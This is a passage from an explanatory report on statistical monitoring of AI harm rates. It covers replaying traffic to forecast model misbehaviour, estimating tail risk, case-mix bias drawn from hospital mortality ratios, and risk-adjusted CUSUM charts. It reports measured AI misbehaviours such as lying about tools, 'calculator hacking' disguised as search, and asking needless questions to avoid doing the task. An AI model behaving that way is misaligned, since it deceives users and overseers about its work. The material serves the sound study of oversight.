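The best-known result concerns forbidden content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, or 92 percent. OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts was right in 7 of 13, and three of its six misses were ties because it found no extremist content in either release. Replay's lead is much narrower in the study's full results, which include smaller changes. There, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27. Across all 20 types of misbehavior, replay was right for 84 percent of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

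The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but they improved the replay setup after the model's release. The table gives six of these forecasts as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
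| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 types of misbehavior but not on the average score, and a statistical test found no evidence of an improvement (p = 0.66). Its gain on lying about tools roughly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

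Replay was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favors replay because the previous rate is necessarily wrong by at least 1.5-fold for those types. Nobody knows in advance which types will change that much.

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search. OpenAI's forecast of the rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. But if the expected count in a monitoring chart were even 1.5 times too high, the chart would not show a 50 percent rise in harm.

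### Separating the prompts from the replay setup

The researchers then looked for the source of the errors. To test the replay setup, they replayed prompts from GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting rates with its real ones. The model and prompts were the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the setup, such as a web search returning different results. To test the effect of the prompts, they also replayed prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic through GPT-5.4 in the same setup and compared the two sets of replayed responses.

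The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's researchers find this encouraging, because they can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They suspect the main fault was that the pipeline generating the responses differed from the live one, and they say they have since corrected this.

The second comparison is more interesting for risk adjustment because it measures how a change of traffic affects a harm rate when the model stays the same. A 2.5-fold difference for one type of misbehavior would be enough to cause a serious false alarm on an unadjusted chart. However, this is an upper figure, and some of it may be noise, because a rate near 1 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 is only two or three cases. Users were also not the only thing that changed, since the prompts included earlier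 replies from two different models.

Rates also varied a lot while the same model was in use. For the median type of misbehavior, rates varied more between weeks of a single deployment than from one deployment to the next. For the types that varied most, the change between deployments was larger. OpenAI changed its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the variation can't all be attributed to users. A developer that wants a stable reference version has to freeze the system prompt and safety filters along with the model, and should log every change to them as it would a new release.

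OpenAI's researchers tested whether outsiders could do the same with public data. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 through each of three models. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

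*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider test with five models. Errors were about 37 times larger for six types of misbehavior involving tools and long tasks than for the other types. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages. Old prompts can therefore serve as a rough baseline for ordinary chat, but probably not for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools.

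Agents are also harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change, and running a model on live systems could do damage. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original run, the code from that time, records of past tool calls, and read-only network access, the judging model chose the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, about what it would get by guessing. OpenAI has since used the approach on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as an earlier model, Sol.

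### Sampling one request many times

Replay can't measure very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to detect behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. The routine English rate in the running example is only four times that limit.

Another way to estimate the risk of a single request is to generate many responses to it. AI systems choose words partly at random, so a request that is refused once may get a harmful answer the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, it answered 74 percent of the questions harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest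 of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

Direct sampling is expensive. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, finding the 96 harms needed for an estimate within 20 percent takes about 960,000 responses to one question. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes. The vector is the difference between the average activity on harmful examples and on harmless ones.
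2. They adjust the unsafe version to stay close to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first few words.
3. They sample k responses from the unsafe version and have a judge mark each as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
4. They correct for the unsafe version's bias by weighting each response:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h × (probability under the original / probability under the unsafe version)

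If a harmful response is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a harm. Angell and colleagues report that the estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 are enough for risks of around 1 in 10,000. But they checked against only 10,000 direct samples per question, which would contain about one harm at that level of risk. They did not directly check their much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion.

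A later comparison was less favorable to the steering method. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival method that uses only the original model. It generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that seem headed toward harm and drop some of the others. It weights the responses so that the estimate stays correct on average. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, the steering method's average estimates were off by 31 to 129 percent and the new method's by 14 to 26 percent. Each average came from only five runs, and the researchers were testing their own method.

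Even the new method can be unreliable in a single run. On a story-writing task with a risk of about 1.2 in 100,000, the average of 40 runs of its best version was within 1 percent of the right answer, but individual runs were typically off by more than the risk itself. That version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The steering method's results varied more than direct sampling's would have with the same number of responses, so its efficiency gains may not extend to every model and type of harm.

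For a monitoring baseline, underestimating the reference version's harms is better than overestimating them, because an overestimate lowers the ratio and can hide a real decline in safety. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risk may prefer an overestimate. They compared methods for estimating how often a small model produces one particular word, at rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Some methods often returned zero, while another tended to overestimate.

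These estimates apply only to the requests supplied. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. The risk of one question is therefore a poor guide to the risk of similar ones. Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen questions, with good results, but those questions were rewordings from the same set. They leave estimates for ordinary traffic to future work.

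A risk model doesn't have to give the exact risk of each wording, as long as its average is right for each group of similar requests. The best way to measure that average with a fixed number of responses is to sample a different request each time. A thousand responses to each of 1,000 requests would give a worse estimate than one response to each of a million requests. Repeated sampling is more useful for measuring the risk of a particular request, such as an attack that thousands of people have copied. Importance sampling can speed this up but requires the AI model's weights, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

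Routine monitoring still needs a fitted model, because a chart that updates after every request needs a probability of harm for each one, and replaying a request shows only whether that one response was harmful. Replay can be used to check the model on current traffic. In the later week of the running example, the model should predict about 71 harms in a random million requests. If the developer replays those requests through the reference version and it produces between about 55 and 87 harms, the difference could be due to chance. If it produces 110, the model probably underestimates the risk of the new traffic, and the developer should correct it before concluding that the current version has become worse.

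## Checking that a characteristic carries the same risk over time

If attacks produced 200 harms per 100,000 requests in the reference period, every request now labelled an attack adds 0.002 to the expected count. This figure is right only if the label still covers the same sort of request. If it doesn't, adjusting for the label can make the comparison worse than not adjusting.

### How adjustment can add bias

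Nicholl (2007), in *Case‐mix adjustment in non‐randomised observational evaluations*, gave the name "constant risk fallacy" to the mistake of assuming that a characteristic carries the same risk in every group or period compared. One of his examples is education, which researchers use as a sign of social position when they compare people's health at different times. The number of people in the UK with higher education had quadrupled, so it may no longer indicate the same level of risk. Nicholl warned that the danger is greatest for characteristics that only stand in for the real cause of risk. Most labels on AI requests, such as language or topic, are stand-ins of this kind because they do no harm in themselves.

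Nicholl was trying to explain a surprising result from *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, which tested four methods of adjustment on studies that did not assign patients to treatments at random. None of the methods adequately removed the bias, and on average the unadjusted results were closer to those of randomized trials than the adjusted ones.

Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, describe two ways this can happen. One is that hospitals record a characteristic differently. In their invented example, two hospitals each treat 7,000 patients who are equally ill and receive equally good care, and 1,500 die in each. Hospital A correctly scores every patient's other illnesses from 0 to 6. Hospital B misses many of these illnesses, so its patients look healthier than they are and its expected deaths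 come to 743 instead of 1,500. B's observed-to-expected ratio is 2.02, compared with 1.00 for A, so adjustment makes B look twice as deadly even though the raw death counts were a fair comparison.

The risk a characteristic carries can also differ even when everyone records it accurately. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals also admit the "walking wounded" as emergencies. An emergency admission carries less risk at those hospitals, so adjusting by the national figure makes too much allowance for it.

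The earlier test, whether a characteristic would be the same at a different hospital, can be adapted to one system monitored over time by checking whether the same request would have received the same label in the reference period. A label that fails this test is unsafe to use, but one that passes can still mislead because the risk associated with it can change. For example, the risk associated with having a degree can change from one decade to the next, even if what counts as a degree stays the same.

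### A broadened attack detector

Suppose the developer in the running example updates its attack detector to catch subtler attacks. The new detector also labels 200,000 routine English requests a week as adversarial, so the adversarial share rises from 1 to 3 percent. The users, their requests and the assistant have not changed.

| Stratum | Requests before | Harms before | Requests after | Harms after | Expected harms after | Ratio |
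|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, English | 8,000,000 | 160 | 7,800,000 | 156 | 156 | 1.00 |
| Routine, other languages | 1,900,000 | 114 | 1,900,000 | 114 | 114 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial prompts | 100,000 | 200 | 300,000 | 204 | 600 | 0.34 |
| All requests | 10,000,000 | 474 | 10,000,000 | 474 | 870 | 0.54 |

The relabelled requests produce 4 harms, but the risk model now predicts 400. The system therefore appears to have become almost twice as safe. Worse, the harm rate could rise by 84 percent in every stratum before the ratio returned to 1.00. The crude rate is still 4.74 per 100,000, which correctly shows no change.

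Direct standardization doesn't solve the problem. The adversarial harm rate has fallen from 200 to 68 per 100,000, so the directly standardized rate falls from 4.74 to 3.42.

The stratum ratios in the table at least show where the problem is, but they can also mislead. A broader detector is likely to pick up the most suspicious of the routine requests. If those requests carried a risk of 20 per 100,000 instead of 2, the English rate would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the adversarial rate from 200 to 80. Two strata would look safer and the third would look the same, even though the system still produced 474 harms.

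*The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found a similar problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When English hospitals changed how they coded sepsis, they changed which patients counted as cases and therefore the expected death rate. This made a center's rates before and after the change hard to compare.

### Four English hospitals

Mohammed and colleagues looked for the fallacy in real data. They studied four hospitals in the West Midlands whose standardized mortality ratios, calculated with the method of the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, ranged from 0.88 to 1.43. The data covered 96,948 admissions in the year from April 2005, 126,695 in the next year, and 62,639 from April to October 2007.

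They used an interaction test, which checks whether the effect of one thing depends on another. Here it checks whether the effect of a characteristic depends on the hospital:

log odds of death = log odds predicted by the national model + hospital effect + (hospital × characteristic) effect

The first term is fixed for each patient. The hospital effect accounts for a hospital having more deaths than predicted among all its patients. The last term, the interaction, should be about zero if the characteristic carries the same risk at that hospital as in the national model.

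Sex and deprivation passed the test. Age had a statistically significant interaction in one year, but it changed the odds of death by only 1 percent for each ten years of age. Two other characteristics had much larger interactions.

- **The Charlson index**, a score for patients' other illnesses. At one hospital, each additional point raised the odds of death by 7 percent more than the model allowed, and at another by 8 percent less. Over the full range of the index, that means odds 50 percent higher or 39 percent lower than the model's.
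- **Emergency admission.** In every hospital and every year, it raised the odds of death by more than the model allowed. The excess ranged from 38 percent at North Staffordshire to 355 percent at Mid Staffordshire.

Mohammed and colleagues looked for the cause of the interaction. North Staffordshire had the lowest mortality ratio and the highest average Charlson score, but its crude death rate and lengths of stay did not suggest sicker patients. It also recorded the most diagnoses per admission. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over the years, the Charlson interaction shrank and was no longer significant in the final period. That fits uneven recording as the cause, but the final period also had half as many admissions as the year before, which would make an interaction harder to detect.

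Their explanation for emergency admissions is less convincing. The share of emergency patients who went home or died on the day they arrived ranged from 10.4 to 20.4 percent. These patients had a death rate of 46 per 1,000, compared with 107 for those who stayed longer. At those rates, going from the lowest share to the highest would reduce the average emergency death rate only from about 101 to 95 per 1,000, which is far too little to account for excesses of 38 to 355 percent. Differences in how many planned patients came in for a single day may explain more, because those patients hardly ever died.

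### The reply from the Dr Foster Unit

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied for the unit in *Monitoring mortality*. They agreed that poor coding affects the ratios but said the important question is by how much, and they called the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. The question of size is fair, because an interaction test shows that a relation differs between hospitals but not how much that difference changes any hospital's ratio.

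The same researchers, Jarman, Aylin and Bottle, later measured this in *Hospital standardized mortality ratios* by recalculating the ratios in several ways, including without any adjustment for other illnesses. The new ratios were highly correlated with the usual ones, but differences of up to 0.10 were common. Even modest changes could move a significant minority of hospitals across the limits that mark a hospital as unusual.

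*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* also supports the reply up to a point. In that study, hospital records captured a typical risk factor in only about half the patients who had it. Adjusted death rates based on these records still had a correlation of 0.91 with rates based on a full review of patients' charts. But when the researchers also used the records to identify who had sepsis, the correlation fell to 0.09. For AI, this suggests taking particular care with a monitoring chart that covers only one topic, because the topic label then determines which requests the chart counts.

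These results mostly concern comparisons between hospitals in the same period, while a developer compares a system with its own past. The Dr Foster researchers Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) maintain that coding has a modest effect within a given year, and that the difference between a ratio of 1.18 and one of 1.22 does not matter for screening. But they accept that more thorough coding over time can change a hospital's predicted mortality, and they cite Mid Staffordshire as an example.

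*Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2011) reports that Mid Staffordshire's standardised mortality ratio fell steadily from a peak of 1.38 in early 2006, while its crude death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Its patients' average score for other illnesses rose from 2.8 in 2006–07 to 4.7 in 2008–09, which raised the number of expected deaths. Bottle and colleagues think it unlikely that the patients had become so much sicker. Meanwhile, a national regulator investigated the hospital's emergency care and found poor standards that had led to unnecessary deaths.

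For about two years, a dangerous hospital seemed to be improving largely because it recorded more illness. This doesn't show that anyone intended the effect. The ratio was still of some use, since high mortality figures prompted the investigation. But the criticism seems strongest for trends, which are what a developer's monitoring chart shows.

### Patients who keep coming back

A characteristic can also mislead because of what counts as one case. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) linked 418,566 admissions at six Dutch hospitals over five years to 240,662 patients. The Dutch mortality model treated each admission as a separate risk. The mortality ratio was 1.27 for patients admitted only once and fell with each additional admission, to 0.35 for those admitted more than 20 times.

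Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hospitals organize care. One hospital may diagnose and treat a patient in a single stay, while another uses two stays and so doubles the patient's expected risk. One patient contributed 3.1 expected deaths over seven admissions, when a patient can contribute at most one actual death. The hospital with the most readmissions had the lowest ratio, 0.65.

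However, much of the fall from 1.27 to 0.35 would occur even with a perfect risk model, because a patient who dies cannot return. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 4 percent risk of death per admission, and half of the survivors come back once. Forty die during the first admission, and about 19 of the 480 who return die during the second. Patients admitted once have 40 deaths against 20.8 expected, a ratio of 1.92. Those admitted twice have 19.2 deaths against 38.4 expected, a ratio of 0.50.

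Van den Bosch and colleagues grouped admissions by their order for each patient (first, second, third and so on), and the ratios stayed between 0.90 and 0.99. They consider that grouping uninformative and propose adjusting for each patient's total number of admissions. But that total depends on whether the patient survived, so the adjustment would break the rule that a characteristic must be fixed before the outcome. The difference between the hospitals is better evidence for their concern, although six hospitals is a very small sample.

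Both problems could arise in AI monitoring. If an app update split each adversarial prompt into three requests, and only the last could produce a harmful output, the expected harms from attacks would rise from 200 to 600 even though the danger hadn't changed. If the developer closes accounts after a harmful output, users with few requests will look riskier than they are, just as patients with one admission did.

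### How labels on AI requests could change meaning

The clinical studies show that a characteristic can carry a different risk at different hospitals and that the way it is recorded can change over time. The AI cases below are based only on reasoning.

The people who use a given language can change over time. Suppose most of an assistant's Hindi users are students who ask about homework, and then a phone company offers the assistant free to all its customers. The new users ask more about illness and money. The language detector works as before, but Hindi requests are now riskier. In an earlier example, the harm rate in other languages rose from 6 to 9 per 100,000 because the system got worse. A change of users could produce the same figures.

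What a task category covers can also change. "Programming" might at first mean questions about a few lines of code, and later include agents that run commands on a company's servers. The label is still accurate, but the reference rate describes only the earlier use.

A characteristic based on an account's history can also carry a different risk when screening changes. If a developer starts to screen accounts more closely, more of them will have earlier flags, and the average flagged account will be less dangerous than before. Similarly, AcademyHealth, a US organization for health services research, points out that people who see more doctors receive more diagnoses, so the same diagnosis may mean something different in Miami than in Minneapolis.

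Finally, a new model version can reverse which requests are risky. An older model may answer harmful requests framed as role-play but fail to decode encoded ones. A more capable successor might refuse the role-play requests but decode and answer the encoded ones.

### Running the checks

The easiest check is to plot the observed and expected counts separately. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for a hospital trust whose ratio had risen from 0.99 to 1.18 in a year. In the detector example, the observed line would stay flat at 474 while the expected line jumped to 870 in the week of the update.

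The developer can also run the interaction test with time periods in place of hospitals:

log odds of harm = log odds from the risk model + b + c × x

Here x is 1 for requests with the characteristic and 0 for others. The term b measures any change since the reference period shared by all requests, and c measures any further change for requests with the characteristic. If e^c is close to 1, the characteristic carries about the same relative risk as before. For adversarial prompts in the detector example, e^c is 0.34.

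With 33 characteristics and a significance threshold of 1 percent, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one will fail the test by luck. The test can also be slow to detect a real change. In a language with 12 expected harms a week, even a 50 percent rise would take several weeks to show clearly. The size of an interaction therefore matters as well as its significance. Recalculating the ratio without the characteristic is one way to judge that size. In the detector example, this changes the ratio from 0.54 to 1.00, which is a large enough gap to need an explanation.

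Checking calibration within each stratum is most informative while the model version, system prompt and filters are frozen. If a stratum's ratio changes by more than chance would explain during that time, the cause must be the requests, their labels or the harm classifier.

When the system has changed too, the developer needs to rerun recorded requests. The table shows how to tell three causes apart. Its last two columns give harms per 100,000 in the affected stratum.

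| Cause | Old requests, relabelled with the current detector | Old requests through the current version | Current requests through the reference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadened attack detector | Adversarial share rises from 1% to 3% | 200, as before | 68 instead of 200 |
| New users of other languages | Labels unchanged | 6, as before | 9 instead of 6 |
| System worse in other languages | Labels unchanged | 9 instead of 6 | 6, as before |

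Relabelling takes few resources because it requires no new responses. Replay also takes few resources for attacks, where 20,000 requests would produce about 40 harms at the old rate and 14 at the new one. But distinguishing 9 from 6 harms per 100,000 in other languages would take around 2 million requests. Comparing one set of replayed responses with another is safer than comparing replayed responses with live rates, because OpenAI's largest errors came from differences between its replay setup and the live product.

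### What to do when a check fails

If the label has changed, an analyst can either keep the old detector running for the chart or apply the new one to stored requests from the reference period and refit the risk model, as with a changed harm classifier. In the example, refitting makes the adversarial reference rate 68 per 100,000, which returns the expected count to 474 and the ratio to 1.00.

If new users have changed what a label covers, a finer label may help, such as language combined with account type. If the reference period contains no users of the new type, replaying their requests through the reference version can supply a baseline.

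If nobody can apply a label consistently, it may be best to drop it. Without the attack label, the detector update would have caused no error, but the adjustment would not account for a real doubling of attacks. In the original example, where the mix shifted to 70, 28 and 2 percent and the system stayed the same, dropping the label would make the ratio 1.45 instead of 1.00.

None of these remedies is right when the system itself has changed. Suppose that in the reference period, 50,000 role-play attacks a week produced 190 harms and 50,000 coded attacks produced 10. A new version reverses the two rates. With the same traffic, there are still 200 harms, and the ratio of observed to expected harms is 1.00. If 80 percent of the 100,000 attacks use code, the new version produces 308 harms where the old one would have produced 92, a ratio of 3.35. If 80 percent use role-play instead, the two counts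 swap and the ratio is 0.30. None of these ratios describes the new version well, so the developer should report the two kinds of attack separately.

Adding this large interaction to the risk model would be a serious mistake. The model would learn that coded attacks are risky for the new version, which would raise the expected count from 92 to 308 and bring the ratio to 1.00. With enough such terms, every version would appear to perform exactly as expected. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* did let the link between patients' conditions and death vary by year, partly because hospitals might have recorded more conditions in later years, but only in a sensitivity analysis to see whether the main results changed. Terms for the current version or period belong in the test for interactions, but the expected count must use reference-period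 performance.

Such a result is easy to explain away, as Mid Staffordshire shows. Mohammed and colleagues found their largest emergency interaction there and judged emergency admission unsafe to adjust for, though they acknowledged that an interaction can also reflect different standards of care. The regulator later found that emergency care at the hospital was poor, so part of that 355 percent may have come from the poor care that the mortality ratio was supposed to detect.

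## Running a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart

An observed-to-expected ratio has to cover a fixed period, and a good length is hard to choose. At the reference rates and mix, a service with 100,000 requests a week has an expected 4.74 harms a week, and chance typically moves the weekly count by about 46 percent. A yearly ratio would be much steadier, but a model that became dangerous in March might go unnoticed until the following January.

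A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running sum of the evidence that performance has worsened and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a control limit. It updates the sum after every case, so it doesn't need a fixed period. E. S. Page devised the method in 1954 for factories, where parts are much alike. Steiner and colleagues adapted it for surgery to account for differences in patients' risks.

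### How the chart adds up evidence

The chart compares two hypotheses. In both, p is the probability of harm that the risk model gives a case.

- **Unchanged performance:** the odds of harm are p / (1 − p).
- **Worsened performance:** the odds of harm are R × p / (1 − p).

R is an odds ratio chosen in advance, often 2. The chart uses odds because doubling a probability of 60 percent would give 120 percent, whereas doubling its odds gives a probability of 75 percent. If performance worsens by this ratio, a probability of harm p becomes Rp / (1 − p + Rp).

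Each outcome then gets a score, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under worsened performance divided by its probability under unchanged performance:

score for a harm = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

score for no harm = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

If R is above 1, a harm has a positive score and a harmless case has a negative one. The sum starts at zero, and each new case changes it as follows:

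new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

The sum can't go below zero. Without this floor, a long run of good results would push the sum far down, and if results later got worse, it would have to climb all the way back before the chart could raise an alarm.

These scores give the shortest average run length when the odds have risen by the factor R, among all scoring schemes with the same average run length under unchanged performance. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, add that the proof of this assumes every patient has the same risk, and that the scores are probably close to the best when risks vary.

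A second chart, with R set to 0.5, can detect improvement. This is useful for safety as well as morale, because if a new model halves the harm rate and the developer keeps the old reference rates, the harm rate could later return to its old level without triggering an alarm.

### Seven years of heart surgery

Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British center from 1992 to 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. They fitted the risk model to the first two years, which had 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, and then ran the chart on the other five years as if they were monitoring at the time. The model used only the Parsonnet score, the preoperative risk rating described earlier:

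log odds of death = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

The paper prints the slope as 0.77, which must be a misprint. That slope would give a patient with a score of 10 a 98 percent risk of death, but the paper gives a risk of 86 percent for the highest score, 71, which requires a slope of about 0.077. Wittenberg (2022) refitted the model to the same 2,218 operations in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* and obtained 0.0768.

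With R = 2, the chart scores a low-risk and a high-risk patient very differently.

| Parsonnet score | Predicted risk of death | Score if the patient dies | Score if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| 50 | 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |

The death of a low-risk patient is strong evidence that something is wrong, and it takes about 28 low-risk survivals to cancel it. The death of a high-risk patient is weaker evidence, and one high-risk survival more than cancels it. Steiner and colleagues set the control limit at 4.5, so a chart starting from zero would raise an alarm after 7 low-risk deaths in a row or 18 high-risk deaths in a row.

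They then charted two groups of operations with and without risk adjustment. The unadjusted chart for the trainee surgeons raised an alarm for improvement around March 1995, and the one for an experienced surgeon raised an alarm for worsening just before the end of 1994. Both alarms disappeared when the scores took account of each patient's risk, because the trainees had received easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones. Without adjustment, the center might have investigated a surgeon who was performing as expected and copied the technique of trainees who were doing no better than expected.

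Steiner and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to see how uncertainty in the fitted risks affected the results. The result for the trainees was robust, but the result for the experienced surgeon was less certain because the adjusted sum briefly crossed the limit in some of the resamples.

In *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes*, Steiner, Cook and Farewell (2001) show that a CUSUM chart can detect a cluster of deaths. They put 230 heart operations on newborn babies, 15 of whom died, in random order, and the chart raised no alarm. They then moved the nine deaths among patients 100 to 230 so that all fell between patients 100 and 150, and the chart raised an alarm at about patient 115. An observed-to-expected ratio for the whole series would be the same both times, because it ignores the order of the deaths.

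### What changes when harm is rare

Even the safest heart operation in these data carried a risk more than ten times that of an adversarial prompt in the running example. At such low probabilities, the chart becomes much simpler. Wittenberg writes both scores as one formula, in which y is 1 for a harm and 0 for no harm:

score = y × ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

The last term is the same as ln(1 + (R − 1)p). For a small number x, ln(1 + x) is almost equal to x, so the score is approximately:

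score ≈ y × ln R − (R − 1) × p

Adding this up over many requests turns the y's into the number of harms and the p's into the expected count. Before the floor at zero, the sum is therefore:

sum ≈ observed harms × ln R − (R − 1) × expected count

With R = 2, a harm from a routine English request scores 0.693 and a harm from an adversarial prompt scores 0.691. Every harm counts almost equally, unlike in surgery, where the scores in the table were 0.67 and 0.26. The chart adjusts for risk through the expected count, by subtracting 0.002 from the sum for each adversarial prompt, 100 times as much as for a routine English request.

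The approximation is off by only about 0.1 percent for a risk of 200 per 100,000, but it would be poor for an attack that succeeds one time in five, where a harm scores 0.51. A developer with such requests in its traffic should use the exact formula.

Hospital data provide a check on the approximation. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, charted newborns in poor condition five minutes after birth at a Bristol hospital, where the reference rate was 0.44 percent. Their risk model fitted poorly, so they made separate charts for first-time mothers and for women who had given birth before. They set R at 1.5 and the limit at 1. Among women who had given birth before, whose reference rate was 0.29 percent, the first alarm came at delivery 393, after four cases. The rare-harm formula gives 4 × 0.405 − 0.5 × 393 × 0.0029, or 1.05, just over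 the limit.

Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, describe a chart of the same form for the time until a hip implant fails. They point out that their charts can rise only when a failure occurs, so it is enough to calculate them at those moments. For an AI system, the developer can therefore update the sum once per harm instead of once per request:

new sum = max(0, old sum − (R − 1) × expected count since the last harm) + ln R

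Suppose R is 2 and the sum is 0.69 after a first harm. If the second harm comes after another 0.2 expected harms, the sum becomes 0.69 − 0.2 + 0.69, or about 1.19. If the third comes after a further 1.5 expected harms, the sum falls to zero before that harm and then rises to 0.69.

Equal scores make the chart vulnerable to clusters of harms. If one attacker succeeds 20 times in an afternoon, those harms add almost 14 to the sum, three times the surgical limit of 4.5. Counting each conversation once doesn't help if the attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt. Gomon and colleagues note that charts of this kind are not designed for clustered failures. A developer could count at most one harm per user per day, if it calculates the expected count the same way.

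### A service with 100,000 requests a week

At 100,000 requests a week, the change of mix in the three-stratum example raises the count from 4.74 to 7.08 harms a week, although the system is the same. The expected count stays at 4.74 on an unadjusted chart but rises to 7.08 on an adjusted one. With R = 2, the harms then add 7.08 × 0.693, or 4.91, to each chart's sum every week. After the expected count is subtracted, the unadjusted sum rises by 0.17 a week (4.91 − 4.74) and the adjusted sum falls by 2.17 (7.08 − 4.91).

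| Situation | Harms per week | Change in unadjusted sum per week | Change in adjusted sum per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, same system | 4.74 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| Later mix, same system | 7.08 | +0.17 | −2.17 |
| Later mix, every harm rate doubled | 14.16 | +5.07 | +2.73 |

These are average drifts, calculated without the floor at zero or chance variation. The adjusted sum can't fall by 2.17 every week, so it stays near zero and occasionally rises when several harms occur close together. In the later mix, chance typically moves the unadjusted sum by about 1.8 a week, far more than its average rise of 0.17.

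A small upward drift is still enough to cause a false alarm. With the surgical limit of 4.5 and harms that occur independently, the unadjusted chart would raise a false alarm about six weeks after the mix changed, on average. The adjusted chart would raise a false alarm about once a year and detect a true doubling in about a week and a half.

The charts detect a change sooner at a larger service. At 10 million requests a week, all the drifts are 100 times as large, and the adjusted chart would detect a doubling in a little over two hours. With the same limit, it would also raise about two false alarms a week, so a service of that size needs a higher limit.

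### Choosing the size of the rise

R affects which changes the chart can detect. If the true harm rate is k times the reference rate in every stratum, the adjusted sum drifts upward only when k × ln R is greater than R − 1, so the break-even value of k is (R − 1) / ln R.

| R | Rise in harm needed for an upward drift |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 82% |

A chart designed to detect a doubling therefore drifts downward after a 30 percent rise. It may still raise an alarm by chance, but this could take a long time. In the earlier case where safer traffic hid a 26 percent rise in every stratum, the adjusted sum would fall by about 0.46 a week with R = 2 but rise by about 0.12 with R = 1.25.

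A low R is slower to detect a large rise, since each harm adds less to the sum. Gomon and colleagues avoid choosing R by estimating it from the data. Their chart considers every possible starting point for the change, and for each one it replaces R with the observed-to-expected ratio since then. When there have been more harms than expected, the evidence is approximately:

observed × ln(observed / expected) − (observed − expected)

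The chart plots the largest value over all the starting points. This protects against a badly chosen R, but the estimate of R takes time to settle, so a chart with the right R may raise its alarm sooner. This method also takes much more computation. A developer could instead run two ordinary charts, one for a 25 percent rise and one for a doubling, and allow for the extra false alarms.

### Why not just plot the excess harms?

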